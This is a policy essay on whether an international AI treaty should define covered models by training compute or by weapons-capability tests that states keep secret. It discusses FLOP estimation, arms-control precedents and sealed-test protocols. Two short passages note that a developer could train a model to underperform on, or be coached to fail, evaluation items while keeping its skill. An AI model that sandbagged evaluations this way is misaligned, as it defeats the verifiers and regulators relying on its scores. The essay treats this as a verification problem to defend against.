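# Training compute thresholds as a substitute for AI capability tests that states cannot share

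## Covered models, training compute and tests that cannot be shared

A training compute threshold is a rule that applies to an AI model once its developer has used more than a stated amount of computation to train it. The European Union's AI Act contains one, and several drafts of an international treaty on advanced AI rely on them. In a treaty, the threshold would determine the covered models, which are those subject to the treaty's obligations. No party would have to test what a model can do. That is much of the appeal, because governments are unwilling to show each other the tests that bear most directly on international security.

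A treaty needs to specify which models it covers, because the term "AI model" includes spam filters and chess engines as well as systems that can help a chemist plan a synthesis, and no government would open all of them to inspection. The parties also need to agree on whether each model is covered. If they cannot, a state may sincerely believe it is complying while its rival believes it is cheating.

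Drafters can define covered models by input or by capability. An input definition is based on what went into a model, such as computation, data or money. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty text, uses an input definition, under which an international authority would monitor training runs above a "Monitored Threshold" of computation. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) lists eight proposals, and the four that give figures range from 10^22 to 10^27 operations. A capability definition is based on what a model can do, such as finding and exploiting unknown flaws in software. The United States has adopted one for domestic use. Under *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), an executive order of June 2026, federal agencies must build a classified process for measuring the cyber capabilities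 of models, and the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models count as a "covered frontier model".

Other things being equal, the capability definition is better because it targets the danger directly. Training compute is only a proxy, as even advocates of compute thresholds concede. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025), for example, recommends the thresholds as a "pragmatic, albeit indirect" measure of risk. The case for using compute depends heavily on how hard it is for states that distrust each other to use capability tests.

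### How developers train a model

General-purpose AI models are neural networks, which use a very large number of adjustable values, called parameters, to turn an input into an output. In pretraining, the developer runs a huge amount of text and other data through the network and repeatedly adjusts the parameters so that the model predicts the data better. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the science with advisers from over 30 countries, this stage takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Post-training then refines the model, either with further training on selected examples or with reinforcement learning, which rewards good outputs and penalises bad ones. Developers may also use distillation, in which a model learns from the outputs of a stronger one. Inference is the use of the finished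 model. Reasoning models use a lot of computation during inference because they work through intermediate steps before they answer.

A model's training compute includes pretraining and post-training but not inference. According to *Beyond Training* (2026), no existing threshold regime attaches any obligation to inference. Reinforcement learning blurs the boundary between training and inference, because the model has to generate answers, as it does at inference, before they can be rewarded.

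### Counting the operations

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. It is measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations, each of which is roughly one addition or multiplication of two numbers. FLOP/s, or floating-point operations per second, measures how fast a chip or data centre works. A slow cluster of chips can reach the same training compute as a fast one by running for longer, so a cap on FLOP/s does not cap training compute, or vice versa.

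Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study for the European Commission's research centre, name two ways of estimating the total. The parameter-based method needs only a multiplication:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

A token is a small piece of text, often a word or part of one. The factor of 6 is the approximate number of operations that training takes per parameter for each token. When a token passes through the network, each parameter takes part in about one multiplication and one addition, which makes 2 operations. Working backwards to find how each parameter should change takes about twice as many, which adds 4 more.

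DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from December 2024, is a good worked example because its developer published the figures. The model has 671 billion parameters, but it is a "mixture of experts", a design that sends each token through only part of the network, in this case about 37 billion parameters (DeepSeek, 2024). DeepSeek pretrained it on 14.8 trillion tokens, so its estimated training compute is 6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion, or about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP.

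Putting all 671 billion parameters into the formula would give about 6 × 10^25 FLOP, eighteen times too much. The error would also change the legal result, because the EU's threshold is 10^25 FLOP and the correct figure is below it. The calculation is simple, but it requires knowing how the model is built.

The other method multiplies the hours that the chips ran by the number of operations they performed per hour. The European Commission (2025) covers a hardware-based approach in its guidelines on the AI Act, and a trade news article, PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines*, reproduces examples of both methods. In one, a model with 3.8 billion parameters and 3.3 trillion training tokens is estimated at 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP, which matches the formula. In another, a model trained for 370,000 chip-hours on Nvidia's H100 is estimated at 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP, or about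 490 trillion operations per second on each chip. The same division can be used to check the figure of 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP for DeepSeek-V3. Its pretraining took 2.664 million chip-hours on the H800, the version of the H100 that Nvidia made for the Chinese market, which works out to about 340 trillion operations per second per chip. The two rates are reassuringly close for different training runs on closely related chips.

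The formula as applied here covers pretraining only. That hardly matters for DeepSeek-V3, because post-training took about 5,000 of its 2.788 million chip-hours, less than 0.2 percent. Another 119,000 went on training the model to handle longer texts, and pretraining took the rest. It would be rash to assume the same of newer models, since Bengio and colleagues report that improvements since January 2025 have come increasingly from post-training and from extra computation at the time of use. DeepSeek's chip-hours also exclude the company's earlier research and trial runs. During post-training, DeepSeek-V3 acquired some of its reasoning ability by distillation from a model in the company's R1 series, so a treaty would have to specify whether the compute used to train the source model counts towards the total for the model distilled from it.

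### What a capability test contains

The idea of testing models for dangerous abilities, as opposed to bias or factual errors, took shape in 2023. Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues (2023), in *Model evaluation for extreme risks*, listed nine capabilities to look for, including cyber-offence and the acquisition of weapons. They distinguished whether a model can cause extreme harm from whether it is inclined to. A capability definition in a treaty needs to cover only ability, because a state or a criminal group could supply the intent.

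A weapons-relevant capability test has a set of tasks and a way of marking them that must distinguish correct answers from ones that only sound correct. It also has an elicitation method, meaning the instructions, software tools and repeated attempts used to draw out the model's best performance. It needs a comparison, such as the scores of human experts, and a pass mark if the result is to decide anything. Some tests are plain question sets. Bengio and colleagues cite one study in which OpenAI's o3, a model from 2025, outperformed 94 percent of domain experts at troubleshooting virology laboratory protocols. Others are uplift studies, which compare how well people carry out a task with and without a model's help, usually with ordinary internet access as the baseline. Uplift studies come closer to measuring what the parties to a treaty would want to know, but they are slower and more expensive.

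### Why governments withhold the tests

Classification is the most obvious obstacle. An examiner must know the right answer to mark a response about weapon design, and that knowledge is a state secret, especially in the nuclear field. Cyber tests raise a related problem. Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025) point out in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* that estimating the threat from AI to a country's digital infrastructure may require detailed knowledge of that infrastructure, which the country would be very reluctant to share with a rival.

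The Federation of American Scientists, in *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), observes that the American order gives no public definition of a covered frontier model and that the NSA's director both sets the standard and applies it, with no outside check on errors. CBS News reported in *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) that the White House finalised a voluntary testing framework in August 2026 but had not released it by 10 September. American developers can ask the government whether a model under development meets the definition, but the order offers foreign governments no such channel, and a treaty partner would have to take the answer on trust.

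Some test content would be dangerous to publish even if no government had classified it. A good set of questions about making a weapon identifies the steps where people fail, and the marking scheme explains how to get past them. The elicitation method is also hazardous, because anyone can use it to draw the same dangerous ability out of a model. Bucknall and colleagues also worry that a numerical score for a dangerous capability lets anyone trying to build that capability measure their progress.

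Disclosing a test can also make its scores unreliable. Bengio and colleagues note that scores overstate a model's ability if the test questions have entered its training data, even by accident. Under a treaty, a developer who wanted to escape the obligations would instead want a low score, and could use the questions to train a model to fail those items while keeping the underlying skill. This would be a problem even for a test that contained nothing secret or hazardous.

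No single concession removes all of these obstacles, because one can be present without another. Two nuclear powers may already know most of what an AI test on nuclear weapons contains, so sharing it would create little hazard between them, but each could still train its own models on it. Declassifying the test would end the secrecy but increase the danger to the public.

### Limits on testing within one country

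Researchers face some of the same barriers even before a foreign government is involved. Bengio and colleagues explain that studying how AI could assist the development of biological or chemical weapons, or publishing the results, may inadvertently break national security law or treaties such as the Biological Weapons Convention and the Chemical Weapons Convention. This risk is greatest for real-world uplift studies. The results may also be "information hazards", meaning information that can do harm once shared. Governments often classify the relevant data, especially data on how states themselves use AI. Some evaluators of chemical and biological risk report their results in little detail, and some withhold them entirely.

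Researchers therefore often use benign proxy tasks instead, which measure how much a model helps with a similar but harmless procedure, such as synthesising a pharmaceutical or culturing low-risk bacteria. One recent study found that models without safeguards helped substantially more than internet access alone on proxy tasks for acquiring a biological weapon. Earlier studies found small effects or none, but they had few participants and used models that soon became outdated. In 2025 several leading developers added safeguards to new models because their own testing could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices.

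The parties to a treaty could share proxy tasks freely, but proxies do not prevent coaching. Somebody also has to establish that success at the harmless procedure predicts success at the harmful one, and the evidence for that is in the material that nobody may share. A state that received only the proxy would have to accept the connection without being able to check it.

### Sharing among partners and among rivals

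Even friendly institutions hesitate to share the details of their tests. *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share* (Thurnherr, 2025) proposes a framework for what the British and American AI safety institutes, government bodies that test advanced models, should pass to an international network of similar institutes. It classifies information by whether it is commercially sensitive and whether a leak could advance AI capabilities or damage national security. Evaluation standards and general testing software are "No Brainers", to be shared by default. Detailed evaluation methods, including the tasks themselves and the techniques for eliciting dangerous capabilities, are in a "Gray Area", to be decided case by case. Sharing them would let more institutes run tests, but a leak could help malicious actors elicit the capabilities the tests are meant to detect. Results obtained before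 a model's release are in a more restricted "High Trust" class. These limits would apply even among partners, since China was not a founding member of the network.

Bucknall and colleagues consider the harder case of geopolitical rivals, with the United States and China as their main example. They compare four technical areas: verification mechanisms, shared protocols, infrastructure and evaluations. For each, they ask whether cooperation would advance dangerous capabilities in general, help the rival in particular, expose sensitive information or create openings for sabotage. They judge verification mechanisms and protocols "less-challenging" than infrastructure and evaluations. A method for attesting to how much compute a training run used, for instance, is unlikely to improve anyone's models. But evaluation work can involve elicitation techniques that improve performance, and joint testing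 may require privileged access to the models and the testing systems, which a participant could compromise.

The ranking is a reasoned judgement by 22 researchers, not a measurement, and since Thurnherr is one of them, the two papers are not fully independent. It also concerns joint research, not the application of a treaty. Verification can expose sensitive information too, since inspectors who enter a data centre to count chips may learn how its owner protects it. Bucknall and colleagues do not advise rivals to stay away from evaluations. They expect little difficulty with tests for false or biased content, and they mention early demonstrations of testing environments that keep the test data private. The difficulty is concentrated in tests for chemical, biological, nuclear and cyber capabilities, which are the tests a security treaty would most need.

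## The case for defining covered models by training compute

Two governments that refuse to show each other their weapons tests could still agree on a number of operations. The reasoning that leads from secret tests to a compute threshold runs as follows:

1. A treaty needs a definition of covered models that every party can apply, with the same result.
2. States cannot share the tests that measure weapons-relevant capability.
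3. The parties can count training compute without those tests.
4. Training compute tracks weapons-relevant capability well enough for the treaty's purpose.
5. The treaty should therefore define covered models by training compute.

No one appears to have published this argument in full. Different people have published its premises separately, mostly to support other conclusions. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, a law journal article, comes closest to stating the secrecy premise. One sentence in it says that it is hard to evaluate whether a model could help make a biological weapon because the task is complex, requires specialist knowledge, and involves information that is sensitive for national security. The article deals mainly with domestic regulation and does not discuss what two rival states should do about the problem.

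### How well the premises hold

States need a common definition of the models an agreement covers. Numerical caps are common in international agreements and prevent disputes about what words mean, according to the commentary in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. *International Agreements on AI Safety*, a review of treaty proposals by Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), describes one that would instead reserve development above a "tolerable" level of risk for an international laboratory. Two governments could sign that text with quite different models in mind.

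A compute threshold avoids this problem only if the parties agree on what to count, and existing texts differ. The EU's AI Act counts all computation used to improve a model before release, including fine-tuning and generating synthetic training data. *Training Compute Thresholds: Features and Functions in AI Regulation* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) would count only pretraining. It found that fine-tuning usually added about 1 percent to the total and that measuring every fine-tuned version again would be a heavy burden. Excluding fine-tuning was reasonable in 2024 but is less so now that developers get more of their improvements from post-training. The draft agreement sets a separate limit for post-training. Because chips can perform more operations per second at lower precision, it also requires developers to report either the equivalent in 16-bit operations or the raw total, whichever is higher.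 Negotiators could settle these drafting problems in an annex without discussing weapons secrets.

The American order of June 2026 is the best current example of test secrecy. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* gives 1 August 2026 as the deadline for defining a covered frontier model. In October, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) still listed as unresolved which models the unpublished framework covers and whether it prevents developers from sharing models with foreign governments.

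Even if a state cannot share a capability test, other states might be able to rely on its result if the parties could devise a protected test, which produces a result they can trust without seeing the test's content. The argument for compute thresholds depends on the stronger claim that other states cannot rely on the result, which advocates of protected tests deny.

The premise that compute can be counted has the broadest support. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) favours building verification around compute because advanced AI requires it, the data centres that supply it are large enough to detect, and governments can restrict access to chips in ways they cannot restrict data or algorithms. Heim and Koessler add that a cloud provider can measure a customer's compute use without seeing the model or its training data. Small or hidden facilities are harder to find, and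 *How to Catch a GPU* identifies finding them as the part of enforcement most likely to fail as a threshold falls.

Counting compute spares a state from disclosing its tests for weapons capabilities, but it may still have to disclose much else. Under the draft agreement, anyone planning a run above the Monitored Threshold must give inspectors supervised access to all the training code and data. In *Proving the Negative*, an essay on the lessons of arms control for AI, Daley (2026) argues that every additional measure of assurance may expose strategically valuable information.

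The case rests mainly on the premise that compute tracks capability well enough. Heim and Koessler break this relationship into three correlations: more compute goes with lower pretraining loss (better prediction of unseen text), lower loss with greater capability, and greater capability with greater risk. None of these is perfect, so they call compute "a very crude proxy" for risk. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) similarly describes the size of a pretraining run as "sometimes a proxy for risk" and states that substantial danger will probably come from post-training or from inference on existing models. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) reports the criticism that cheap reasoning models have already made the EU's compute threshold "structurally obsolete".

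A weapons treaty that sets its compute threshold for general-purpose models is likely to miss specialised tools that could help design weapons. Heim and Koessler put the training compute of AI tools for biology at about a hundredth of that of general-purpose models. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* describes MegaSyn, a tool for designing drug molecules. When its users set it to seek toxicity instead of avoiding it, it produced tens of thousands of toxic candidates in under six hours. Some were known agents, and others were new compounds predicted to be at least as lethal.

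How much such failures matter depends on what the treaty requires of covered models. Daley considers a modest bargain in which the United States and China declare large training runs in advance and accept monitoring of them, so that neither takes the other by surprise. Compute can be a rough predictor of capability for that purpose, since each state would want to know about a rival's very large training run even if the resulting model is less capable than expected. A ban needs a much more accurate predictor, because every error either forbids a harmless model or permits a dangerous one.

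A capability definition has a similar problem. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) points out that even if inspectors proved that a model used fewer than X operations, or that it scored below Y on a test, the parties would still need a separate analysis of whether either rule addressed their concern.

Even if all four premises are true, the conclusion does not follow unless compute is also better than every other measure that states could share, including chip counts, spending and the results of protected tests.

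### Reasons that do not depend on secrecy

Advocates of compute thresholds have mostly relied on other reasons. Heim and Koessler, who were writing about domestic regulation, name six useful features of training compute:

- It tracks risk, if crudely.
- It is cheap and simple to measure.
- It is hard to evade, because a developer who uses less of it with the same methods gets a weaker model.
- Developers can estimate it before training starts.
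- Outsiders can verify it.
- It tracks cost, so a threshold can spare small firms and universities.

They then judge capability evaluations by the same features, and find that evaluations track risk better than training compute does, track cost about equally well, and do worse on everything else. Small changes in the wording of a question can change a model's score, and it is hard to prove that a model lacks an ability. A developer can pick favourable tests or train a model to underperform on them. Nobody can evaluate a model that does not yet exist, and an outside examiner needs far more access to evaluate a model than to count the chip-hours used to train it.

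Heim and Koessler do not consider whether tests are classified when they make this comparison. Their closest concern is that published results might reveal a company's algorithmic progress, which is a commercial secret rather than a military one. If every government published its weapons tests, outside verification would become somewhat easier, but so would cheating, and most of the case for compute would still hold.

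Of the features that favor compute thresholds, high training cost is the most likely to fade. In 2024 Heim and Koessler estimated that 10^25 operations cost about $7 million in rented chips and 10^26 about $70 million. They also cite research finding that the computation a dollar buys from AI chips doubled every 2.1 years. As prices fall, a fixed threshold covers more developers, and inspectors have more to monitor.

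The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wrote the draft agreement, puts timing first among its reasons for using compute. Its *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* says that the agreement would ideally limit capabilities directly. But a developer learns what a model can do only after training it, and "by then it might be too late", because a sufficiently dangerous AI may be impossible to contain. A compute limit can apply before the model exists. It also makes accidental violations less likely, since a developer can calculate how many operations a run will take before starting it, but nobody can be sure in advance what the resulting model will be able to do. The institute also cites outside verification and cost, in a list adapted from Erben and colleagues.

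The timing argument would hold even if states could share every test. It is strongest for the institute's own goal of preventing artificial superintelligence, a system so capable that creating it could itself be the catastrophe. It is weaker for a treaty on weapons. A model that could help someone build a chemical weapon causes harm when someone uses it, so a test between training and release may still come in time, as long as nobody steals the model first and its owner isn't the one who wants the weapon.

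The secrecy argument, by contrast, applies to existing models as much as to planned ones. Reliable capability forecasts would solve the timing problem but not the secrecy problem, while tests that states could share would solve only the secrecy problem.

Another difficulty in applying the domestic case to a treaty is that it relies on capability tests, and states will not share the ones for weapons. Heim and Koessler want compute to serve as an "initial filter" that picks out the models that deserve attention, after which capability evaluations help decide what their developers must do. They say explicitly that compute alone should generally not determine which safety measures a developer has to take. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* takes the same view.

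A treaty could let each state run the second stage with its own secret tests, but the other parties would again have to trust its word. It could instead impose only obligations that need no second stage, such as declaring large runs and protecting the finished model from theft. Heim and Koessler's reasoning supports this option well, since they accept reporting duties and precautionary security based on compute, as long as developers can later drop precautions that prove unnecessary. Or the treaty could use compute alone to determine everything, including what to ban, as the institute's draft largely does. That goes well beyond the filter Heim and Koessler defend, so it depends on the institute's own argument about irreversible danger.

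### Thresholds in law and in draft agreements

There is little agreement on where to set the threshold. Scholefield and colleagues collected thresholds from several earlier proposals, including treaty plans by Miotti and Wasil and by Bilge, a certification scheme by Trager and colleagues, and the platform of the campaign group PauseAI. The table lists these alongside the institute's draft, the two best-known government thresholds and a California bill, SB 1047.

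| Instrument | Threshold (FLOP) | Consequence for models above it | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10^25 | Presumption of systemic risk, with duties to notify, evaluate, mitigate, report incidents and secure the model | Adopted June 2024; the European Commission may amend the figure |
| US Executive Order 14110 | 10^26, or 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data | Reports to the government on training plans, security and test results | Issued October 2023; President Trump revoked it on taking office |
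| California SB 1047 | 10^26, with computing costs above $100 million | Coverage by the bill's safety rules | The legislature passed it; the governor vetoed it |
| *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* | 10^22 | Advance approval and monitoring | Draft |
| The same draft | 10^24, or 10^23 for post-training of older models | Ban | Draft |
| Miotti and Wasil | 10^21 | International regulation | Proposal |
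| Bilge | 10^23 | Development only in a joint international laboratory | Proposal |
| Bilge | 2.5 × 10^25 | Ban | Proposal |
| Trager and colleagues | 10^24 | International regulation | Proposal |
| PauseAI | 10^25 | International regulation | Proposal |

The figures in the table range from 10^21 to 10^26, a factor of 100,000. Some of this range reflects different aims. Heim and Koessler suggest that stricter requirements should have higher thresholds, so that they apply to fewer developers. The institute's draft does the opposite, banning training at a tenth of the compute that triggers only testing and reporting duties in the EU.

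Its authors justify the low figure by arguing that nobody knows how many operations it would take to train a superintelligence, and that a driver in fog who knows there is a cliff ahead should brake. They describe the choice as a gamble that 10^24 operations are not enough to train one with the methods and data available before the agreement. They did not believe that the leading models of the time were dangerous in the relevant sense, although those models were already far above the threshold. A run of 10^24 operations would cost around a million dollars, which a great many organisations could afford.

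A second limit in the draft is meant to make the low figure enforceable. Nobody may keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100 chips outside monitored facilities. The institute calculates that 16 H100s would need 730 days to reach 10^24 operations, assuming each runs at its full rated speed of 989 trillion operations per second. At the 340 to 490 trillion that closely related chips have achieved in training, they would take between four and six years. But at full speed, the same 16 chips would pass the Monitored Threshold of 10^22 operations in about a week.

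The two government thresholds are weaker precedents than they look. Under the AI Act, a model poses systemic risk if it has "high impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Training with more than 10^25 operations only creates a presumption that a model has them. The provider can try to rebut that presumption, and the Commission can designate a model below the threshold. This works because a single regulator oversees all the providers. Rival states would have no regulator to judge rebuttals unless they created one and trusted it with the evidence.

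Any foreign government could have applied the American 10^26 figure to a model whose training compute it knew, but none can apply the classified process that the June 2026 order later set up. President Trump revoked the earlier order and many others at once, and the new one covers only cyber capabilities, so the change should not be read as a considered verdict against compute. But it does suggest that a government with its own tests may prefer them to a number, even if the number would be easier for others to use.

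### What arms control treaties counted

Earlier treaties often regulated something visible in place of the thing governments feared. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 limited the displacement of warships, a rough stand-in for fighting power. The closest parallel to a compute threshold is START I, the 1991 treaty on American and Soviet strategic nuclear weapons. Satellites could photograph missile silos and bombers, but the images could not show how many warheads were inside a missile. The negotiators therefore agreed to count every deployed missile of a given type as carrying the same fixed number of warheads, whatever it actually carried. They knew that some of the treaty's counts were inaccurate. For example, a heavy bomber without long-range cruise missiles counted as one warhead, however many bombs it could hold.

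START I shows that rivals can accept a crude proxy if both can apply it, and that states will agree to limits below what they already have. According to the commentary in the institute's draft, each side had to phase out more than four thousand warheads. However, the treaty did not rely on attribution alone, because inspectors could directly check selected missiles to confirm that they carried no more than the attributed number of warheads. A compute threshold has no equivalent check if states really cannot share their weapons tests.

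The Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974 shows that compliance with a numerical limit can be hard to measure. The treaty capped American and Soviet underground nuclear tests at 150 kilotons, a limit as specific as 10^25 operations. Each side had to estimate the size of the other's explosions from seismic waves, but the same explosion produces a stronger signal in some kinds of rock than in others. In the 1980s American officials accused the Soviet Union of probable violations, while some seismologists replied that formulas based on the Nevada test site overestimated the size of Soviet tests. The treaty came into force only in 1990, after the two governments agreed on measurements at the test sites.

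Inspectors who have the records of a training run can measure its compute more easily than they could measure the yield of an underground explosion. Without those records, an estimate of compute can be as far off as an estimate of yield. For example, someone who knew the total size of DeepSeek-V3 but not its design would greatly overestimate its training compute, because the model uses only a fraction of its parameters to process each token.

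Daley cites the 1963 negotiations over a complete ban on nuclear tests. The Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year to police the ban, and the United States asked for seven. Seismologists could not always tell a test from an earthquake, so both figures were political judgements about how much doubt was tolerable. The talks failed, and the treaty signed that year left out underground tests, the only category that needed intrusive inspection. A treaty that covers only what the parties can easily observe may leave out much of what they set out to control.

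Daley calls the analogy with AI "methodological, not strategic". Some nuclear agreements rested partly on each side accepting that it was vulnerable to the other. If a lead in AI could turn into a lasting monopoly, the leader would have little reason to accept any limits, however accurately the parties could count what was being limited.

The comparison with START I is weakest on software. Missiles became more accurate over the years, but published research did not raise the number of warheads that a given type could lift. A better training method, by contrast, needs no new chips. Once it is public, every developer who adopts it gets a more capable model from 10^24 operations, although nothing that inspectors count has changed. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute cites an estimate that the compute needed for a given capability falls about threefold each year.

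The institute's answer is to restrict the research as well. Its draft would allow monitored training runs to use only techniques on an approved list. The institute says that compute tracks capability reasonably well, "especially when algorithmic progress is restricted". A treaty that adopted the threshold but left research unrestricted would not meet the condition the institute relies on.

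## The case for capability definitions with protected tests

A treaty could cover any model that can do certain things, such as give a trained chemist substantial help in making a nerve agent, instead of any model trained with more than a set amount of compute. Supporters argue that this fits the treaty's purpose better, because governments are worried about AI-assisted weapons rather than computation itself. A compute threshold covers a harmless video or translation model trained with a lot of compute, and misses a dangerous model trained with little, such as a specialised tool like MegaSyn. A capability definition avoids both mistakes to the extent that its test is accurate.

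Some defenders of compute thresholds accept this ranking. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) calls model capabilities a better proxy for risk than training compute. Leonie Koessler also co-wrote the defence of compute thresholds discussed above, so the two positions are closer than they first appear.

The same paper describes a third kind of limit, the risk threshold, which directly sets how much harm would be too much. For example, it might cap how many percentage points a model may add to the chance that criminals cause a given amount of economic damage. Estimates of such risks are too unreliable to decide individual cases, so Koessler and colleagues would use them mainly to set the capability limit. Analysts would map the steps from a model's abilities to the harm, then work out the level of ability at which the risk becomes unacceptable.

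Treaty drafters could use this division of labour by putting a risk threshold, which contains no weapons knowledge, in the public text and letting each state work out privately which score on its own secret test corresponds to it. The other parties would still have to accept that calculation, and Koessler and colleagues warn that risk thresholds may create an incentive to produce artificially low estimates.

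The main reply to the secrecy argument is that a state may be able to prove a test's result while hiding its content. Arms control has a partial precedent in the Open Skies Treaty, which allows unarmed observation flights over other members' territory. According to Bucknall and colleagues, the aircraft may carry only certified sensors of a fixed resolution, and the observed country may inspect the aircraft beforehand or supply its own. The parties agreed in advance how much a flight would reveal, and a protected test would similarly reveal only a score. The comparison is imperfect because both sides can understand an aerial photograph, but only whoever wrote a secret test knows what a score on it means.

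### States that test their own models

In the simplest arrangement, each state tests its own models and reports which ones reach the treaty's capability limit. The other parties have to trust that the test is good, that the evaluators used the right model and tried hard, and that the report is honest. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, by Aaron Scher and Lisa Thiergart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, rates self-reporting as feasible within a year but says it "provides very little confidence on its own".

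The United States has begun running a domestic system of this kind. Executive Order 14409, as printed in the Federal Register, lets developers give the government access to a covered frontier model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. The National Security Agency's classified cyber threshold determines which models are covered, and the agencies share their assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate".

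Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (2026) relayed unconfirmed reports that the framework covers closed-source models with state-of-the-art capabilities that present national security risks. *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (Allen, 2026) also describes a review of models whose developers do not release their code. If the framework covers only closed models, its definition would not suit a treaty with China, because Chinese developers such as DeepSeek publish their models' parameters, and a dangerous model is harder to control once anyone can download it.

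The administration now keeps the terms of testing secret as well as the test. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) noted in August that the order classifies the benchmark and the threshold but not the voluntary framework. Protect Democracy, the nonprofit that published Allen's account, sued for the framework on 1 September. According to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*, the administration then declined to produce key documents despite an agreement it had made with the group that month.

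Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) summarises the government's reply of 30 October. Officials had found 30 records, totalling 60 pages, and withheld them all. They include a seven-page document dated 31 July, "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models". The government argued that disclosure could cause "grave damage to national security". Another 28 are messages telling AI companies which trusted partners may have early access to a covered model. The earliest is from 25 June, so officials seem to have been treating at least one model as covered five weeks before they finished the framework. The reply did not identify the models the framework covers, which Conner had listed as an open question earlier in October.

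Outsiders can still infer some results from how the government treats particular models. Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, also by Conner, describes two cases from June. On 12 June the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, which ended public access to them. Two weeks later OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request. Conner calls this licensing in practice, although by its own terms the order authorises no licensing requirement. A foreign intelligence service might conclude that these models had reached the American threshold, but it could not tell how close any other model had come. Even that conclusion would be uncertain, because both events took place before the framework was complete and the government may have acted on other grounds.

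The United States might disclose more under a treaty, where it would get something in return. But so far it has not published even a list of the cyber abilities that count, which would reveal much less than the test itself.

Scher and Thiergart describe several ways to strengthen self-reporting. Foreign inspectors could watch the tests, a verifier could repeat some of them, and outsiders could query the public version of a model to check that it performs like the one the state says it tested. Inspection and repeat testing lose much of their value when the test can't be shared. Inspectors who aren't allowed to see the questions can confirm only that some test was run on the right model, and a verifier can't repeat questions it doesn't have. Intelligence agencies could also look for signs that a state is using far more capable models than it has declared. Scher and Thiergart expect this to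 be hard for two important uses, AI development and cyber operations, and cyber operations are among the dangers a weapons treaty would most need to cover.

### Proxy tasks and sealed questions

A second approach uses proxy tasks, the harmless procedures that evaluators use in place of dangerous ones. Suppose a state gives 30 models both a secret test on nerve agents and an open test on making a pharmaceutical, and finds that the models scoring above 70 percent on the open test are the ones that reach the danger level on the secret test. It could then propose 70 percent on the open test as the treaty's limit without sharing the secret test.

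The other parties must trust that state's calibration, but they can check it indirectly. If anyone can download the 30 models, a rival can run its own secret test on them and see what limit it gets. Two states that get 70 and 72 percent have supported each other's findings without sharing any secret questions. If one gets 70 and the other 95, they know they disagree about the danger, but neither can find out why. States also have a reason not to cheat on the calibration by arguing for too high a limit, because that would free their rivals' models as well as their own.

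Coaching is a more serious problem, since everyone can see the proxy tasks. Results on the open test may also stop predicting results on the secret one for models trained by newer methods, which could be good at the secret task and mediocre at the open one. The states that hold the secret test would have to repeat the calibration regularly, and other states would have to trust them each time.

Another method lets a state that writes a secret test prove later that it did not change the questions. It uses a cryptographic hash, a short string that a computer calculates from a file. In practice, nobody can work backwards from the string to the file or find a second file with the same string. The state publishes the hash before anyone takes the test and releases the test years later, once it is no longer sensitive. Anyone can recalculate the hash and confirm that the state did not make the test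 harder after seeing a rival's model, or easier for a model of its own. Before calculating the hash, the state should add a long random number to the file so that nobody can use the hash to confirm a guess about the contents.

Until a test is released, the other parties have to trust its author completely about its quality. Even after the release, they can only expose cheating that has already happened. Some tests, especially those on nuclear weapons, may never be safe to release.

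The author could shorten the wait by publishing a separate hash for each question and letting the other side choose a few at random for its inspectors to read. If a tenth of the questions on a long test are worthless, 20 random choices will include at least one of them with probability 1 − 0.9^20, or about 88 percent. The inspected questions are no longer secret and need replacing. The method therefore suits material that a state would show to a few foreign officials, which does not include warhead design.

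### A sealed test, step by step

Scher and Thiergart set three conditions for a test that rivals can rely on. The evaluators must have the right model, each side's secrets must stay protected, and the test must measure what it is supposed to. For the first two, they propose a trusted execution environment, a protected part of a computer that keeps its contents hidden even from the machine's owner and can prove which program it is running.

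Imagine that State A has written a secret test and State B has trained a model. Their procedure could go as follows:

1. A and B agree on a program that will put the questions to the model, mark the answers and report the result. Both sides read all of its code. The questions, the marking key and the model are inputs to the program, so they remain private.
2. B records a hash of the finished model, including its parameters and the code that runs it. To link the model to a declared training run, inspectors repeat parts of that run and compare the hash of the resulting parameters.
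3. The chip proves that it is running the agreed program in a sealed environment. Only then do A and B supply the keys that unlock the test and the model inside it.
4. The program runs the test and marks it there. Software has to do the marking, because a human examiner would see both sides' secrets.
5. The environment releases the score and a hash of the model it tested. The chip signs both with a private key that never leaves it.
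6. A's inspectors compare this hash with the one from step 2. Later they compare it with a hash from the computers on which B uses the model. If B has substituted another model, the hashes will not match.

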